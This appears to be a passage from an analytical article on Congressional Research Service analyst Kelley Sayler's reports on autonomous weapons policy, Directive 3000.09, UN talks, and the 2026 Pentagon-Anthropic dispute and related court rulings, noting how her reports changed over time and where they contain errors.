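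R45178 covers AI's possible effects on war in more detail than the survey does. It weighs potential gains, such as faster decisions and machines that don't tire, against the risks that systems might behave unpredictably, produce results that can't be explained or be manipulated by an enemy. A few analysts expected AI to have little effect on combat, but most expected at least gradual change, and some expected a revolution.

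By November 2020 she had updated the figures and added the inspector general's audit and an $800 million contract to "bring AI to the battlefield", awarded that May to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Other passages did not change, including the Congressional Research Service's January 2019 statement to Congress that experts generally agreed general AI was "many decades" away.

The evidence for that sentence was probably older still. In 2020 its footnote read "Ibid.", referring to the source just before it, an April 2020 Pentagon guide to machine learning. The guide didn't exist when the sentence first appeared, so the footnote had most likely referred to the 2016 White House report now cited just before the guide. Experts no longer agree that general AI is even roughly "many decades" away, and the heads of some leading AI companies expect it within a few years.

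### Her other CRS papers

Outside AI, Sayler has written most about hypersonic weapons. Among other questions, *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2025) asks Congress whether faster development is necessary and feasible, and whether the weapons call for new arms control. Its title page, dated 12 August 2025, calls her a Specialist, so CRS had promoted her from Analyst since February 2024. Leonard David (2025), a space journalist, noted a further update to the report later in August.

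Sayler has also written papers with colleagues. *Cyber and artificial intelligence provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Theohary and Sayler, 2026) covers that year's defence policy law. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) was referring readers to a joint paper on hypersonic missile defence. CRS lists her as the only author of its short primer on emerging technologies, and the January 2026 paper that Army Recognition described appears to be the primer's newest version.

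| Number | Title | Co-authors | Latest known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| R45811 | *Hypersonic Weapons: Background and Issues for Congress* | None | 27 August 2025 |
| IF11623 | *Hypersonic Missile Defense: Issues for Congress* | Hannah D. Dennis, Jennifer DiMascio | In use in May 2026 |
| IF11105 | *Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies* | None | 6 January 2026 |
| – | *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* | Catherine A. Theohary | 2026 |

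## Her papers on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Sayler has written three short CRS papers on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which choose and attack targets on their own once activated. The oldest, IF11150, is a primer on American policy first published in March 2019. The others cover the United Nations talks on these weapons and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

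### The primer on US policy

Sayler begins the latest known version of the Congressional Research Service primer, dated 26 March 2026, by writing that, "[c]ontrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). She is right, and War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, finds the same error among Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites an example from the trade publication Breaking Defense, which wrongly said it was "official Defense Department policy" that a human must take part in the decision to kill.

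The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further help. With a human "on the loop", it does the same while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "in the loop", it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A guided missile that steers itself after launch still has a human in the loop, because a person chose what it would hit. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

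Sayler then distinguishes human judgment from control of the weapon. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She explains that this doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each attack. People must decide how, when, where and why to use it and ensure that its use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the weapon can then pick its own targets.

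Sayler quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objects that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. The group prefers the word "control", which covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. Sayler does not include this objection.

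The boundaries between the categories are also less clear than they look in the primer. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected.

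Before the military can use one of these weapons, testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. Retesting could be demanding for any weapon that relies on a frequently updated AI model.

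Three senior officials must also approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Sayler writes that the review applies to "covered" systems but does not list the exemptions. According to Human Rights Watch, one exemption covers certain local defences against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those defences target equipment rather than people.

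Congress has added reporting duties through three annual defence laws. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The newest law, for fiscal year 2026, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

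### How the primer changed

Much of the primer's text is the same in every version, so Sayler's edits are easy to find.

| Version | Does the United States have LAWS? | Who approves a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | It "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" | At both stages: the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the under secretary for either acquisition or research |
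| May 2023 | Same words | At both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the one for acquisition before fielding |
| January 2025 | It "is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory" | As in May 2023 |
| March 2026 | Senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | As in May 2023 |

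Sayler weakened her statement about American weapons each time she changed it. In September 2022, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the United States was not developing LAWS and that no weapon had gone through the senior review. In November, the wording was that the country was "not currently known to be developing" them. By May 2023, the primer no longer included the sentence. Human Rights Watch quoted the November wording as evidence that the review process was too secretive. It dated the finding to 2019, the year of the first version, although its footnote cites the November 2022 text.

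These edits are not evidence that the United States has built LAWS. An analyst who relies on public sources can't rule out a secret programme, and the later wording is more careful to allow for one. Another edit is harder to explain as caution. The January 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service primer included the question of whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its development of LAWS. The March 2026 version changed this to "slow or accelerate", which implies that development has already started. Sayler cites no evidence that it has, and she writes on the first page that officials haven't confirmed it. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the US military had deployed offensive weapons of this kind, but it mentioned projects that might eventually qualify, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

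The list of approvers changed because the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose drone counts Sayler had used in 2015, was by then in charge of emerging capabilities policy at the Pentagon. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood it the same way.

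Two other passages disappeared from the primer after the revision. The 2022 version specified that a waiver could not remove the need for a legal review. Later versions omit this, and Sayler doesn't explain whether the rule had changed or she had shortened her summary. The 2022 version also quoted a requirement that weapons be robust against failures that could let unauthorised people take control of them. Human Rights Watch noticed that the revised directive no longer referred to control, and a Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had removed the reference for "technical accuracy". Sayler updated the quotation without mentioning the removal.

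In March 2026 she missed a small change in the definition of an autonomous weapon. She still quoted it with the words "a human operator", as in the 2012 directive, but the 2023 text has only "an operator". The meaning is the same, because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person. In her Anthropic paper, published two weeks earlier, she had put "a human" in square brackets to mark the words as her own addition.

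### The talks at the United Nations

Sayler's second paper, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2021), covers talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Countries have discussed LAWS there since 2014, and in 2017 they set up a formal group of government experts. The talks work by consensus, so a ban is unlikely while the United States and others don't support one.

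In an undated copy of the paper, the Congressional Research Service reports that the countries in the talks regard any ban as preemptive, meaning it would come before the weapons were in use. Some of Sayler's examples cast doubt on whether a ban would be preemptive. Former defense secretary Mark Esper had pointed to Ziyan, a Chinese company that advertised a fully autonomous helicopter drone and had reportedly exported it to the Middle East. She also cites a report by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the United States developed lethal autonomous weapon systems in the 1980s but no longer has any.

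In her 2020 testimony, Sayler said that 25 countries and 100 non-governmental organisations wanted a preemptive ban. In the March 2026 primer, the figures are about 30 countries and 165 organisations, the same as in September 2022, although she still writes of "a growing number of states" that want regulation or a ban.

The figure of 30 also leaves out countries that want something short of a complete ban. In February 2023 Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 that considered a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions necessary and achievable. It also wrote that a majority of states supported some kind of binding rules. A member of Congress who read only the primer would underestimate how many governments disagree with American policy, which favors voluntary commitments. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the US declaration on responsible military use of AI.

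In 2025 the primer included a question for Congress about what role the United States should play in the UN talks and a reference to Sayler's paper on them. She had removed both by March 2026.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Congressional Research Service published the first version of Sayler's Insight *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* on 13 March 2026. She updated it on 21 April.

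Her account starts in July 2025, when the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Anthropic, the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The military also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using its model. Officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them, and asked it and other AI companies to permit use for "all lawful purposes".

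Anthropic was willing to change some of its terms but refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it.

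Sayler presents the Pentagon's demand as a result of Anthropic's questions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a broader cause: on 9 January Hegseth had ordered the whole department to adopt a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Sayler doesn't mention that order, and without it the demand looks more like a reaction to one company.

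She notes that the Pentagon "is not publicly known to be using Claude" or any other leading AI model within autonomous weapons. As far as the public knew, then, the two sides were arguing about what the military might do later. A promise to obey the directive would not have settled the dispute because, as she repeats here, the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

However, the word "within" matters because Claude could help choose targets without being part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the Insight, argues that software that selects targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, Sayler's statement would need checking again.

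She lists three kinds of action Congress could take if it decides that "more oversight is needed": writing the directive's requirements into law, asking the Pentagon for more notifications, and withholding money from autonomous weapons or from particular uses of AI. She offers no option for legislators who think that suppliers shouldn't limit the military. She also doesn't suggest changing the government's power to label an American company a supply-chain risk, which brought the dispute to court. She doesn't discuss mass surveillance, the other use Anthropic refused, any further. Lawmakers had been hearing about it since February, when a letter described in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) urged committees to demand documents on AI in both surveillance and weapons.

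In March the Congressional Research Service described the Maduro operation and then noted that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits uses such as designing weapons or inciting violence. In the April update Sayler joined the two facts with "although", which suggests that the operation may have broken the policy. Nothing she cites about the operation shows that anyone used Claude for either purpose.

### Her mistake about the courts

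Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused the company's request for a stay. In the April Insight, Sayler incorrectly writes that the refusal had the effect of "undoing the lower court's injunction".

The government had designated Anthropic twice, under different laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one designation used section 3252 of title 10, a narrower law for military supply chains, and the other used section 4713 of title 41, which covers purchasing across the federal government. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in the California court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It challenged the section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, as the law requires.

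The appeals court's order concerned only the section 4713 designation, as the text reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. The government's appeal against the California injunction was before the Ninth Circuit, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in May. On the day of the D.C. Circuit's order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the California judge was still blocking the broader government ban.

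Sayler may have meant that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, which was true. But members of Congress who relied on her sentence would have thought that no court order was protecting the company. The confusion may have arisen because her description of the dispute mentions only one designation.

Courts later ruled differently on the two designations. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim" because the whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court found the section 3252 designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The government then told the D.C. Circuit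 that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September that court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

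### The directive after June 2026

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also required agencies to make sure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that observers largely took the rule on contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

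By 2 December there was still no reliable public report of a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was meanwhile setting up this command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027. If Hegseth has changed the directive without announcing it, the law still requires him to notify the defence committees. Sayler's primer dates from ten weeks before the memorandum, so it describes the 2023 rules and doesn't mention the president's order for new ones.

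In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, one of the options in her Insight, as Liang reports. The bill would also require ways for people to supervise and stop the weapons, and would forbid the use of AI or autonomous systems to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang traces most of the Senate text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and nothing connects it to Sayler's paper. Also in June, Senator Ruben Gallego sent the Pentagon questions about the directive, including what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He cited the directive and the memorandum directly (Gallego, 2026).

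Her influence on the press is easier to document. USNI News, a naval news site, carried the November 2021 version of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) primer under its own headline. In 2026 Army Recognition praised CRS for carefully defining LAWS in her primer on emerging technologies. It also highlighted the primer's reference to General Paul Selva, who argued before Congress in 2017 against letting robots decide whether to take a human life. Most published criticism has been about the directive rather than her description of it.
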